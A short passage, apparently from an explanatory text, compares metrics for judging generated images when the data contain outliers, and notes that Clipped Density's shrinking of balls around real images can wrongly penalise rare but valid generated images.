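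If the data contain outliers, the evaluator should avoid the 2019 precision and recall and symmetric precision, which all failed the outlier check. The clipped scores are a better choice, but Clipped Density shrinks up to half of the balls around real images, including those around unusual photographs that belong in the data. A good image of something rare may then count as unrealistic. The evaluator should look at the generated images that lose credit when the balls shrink to see whether they are faulty or just uncommon.
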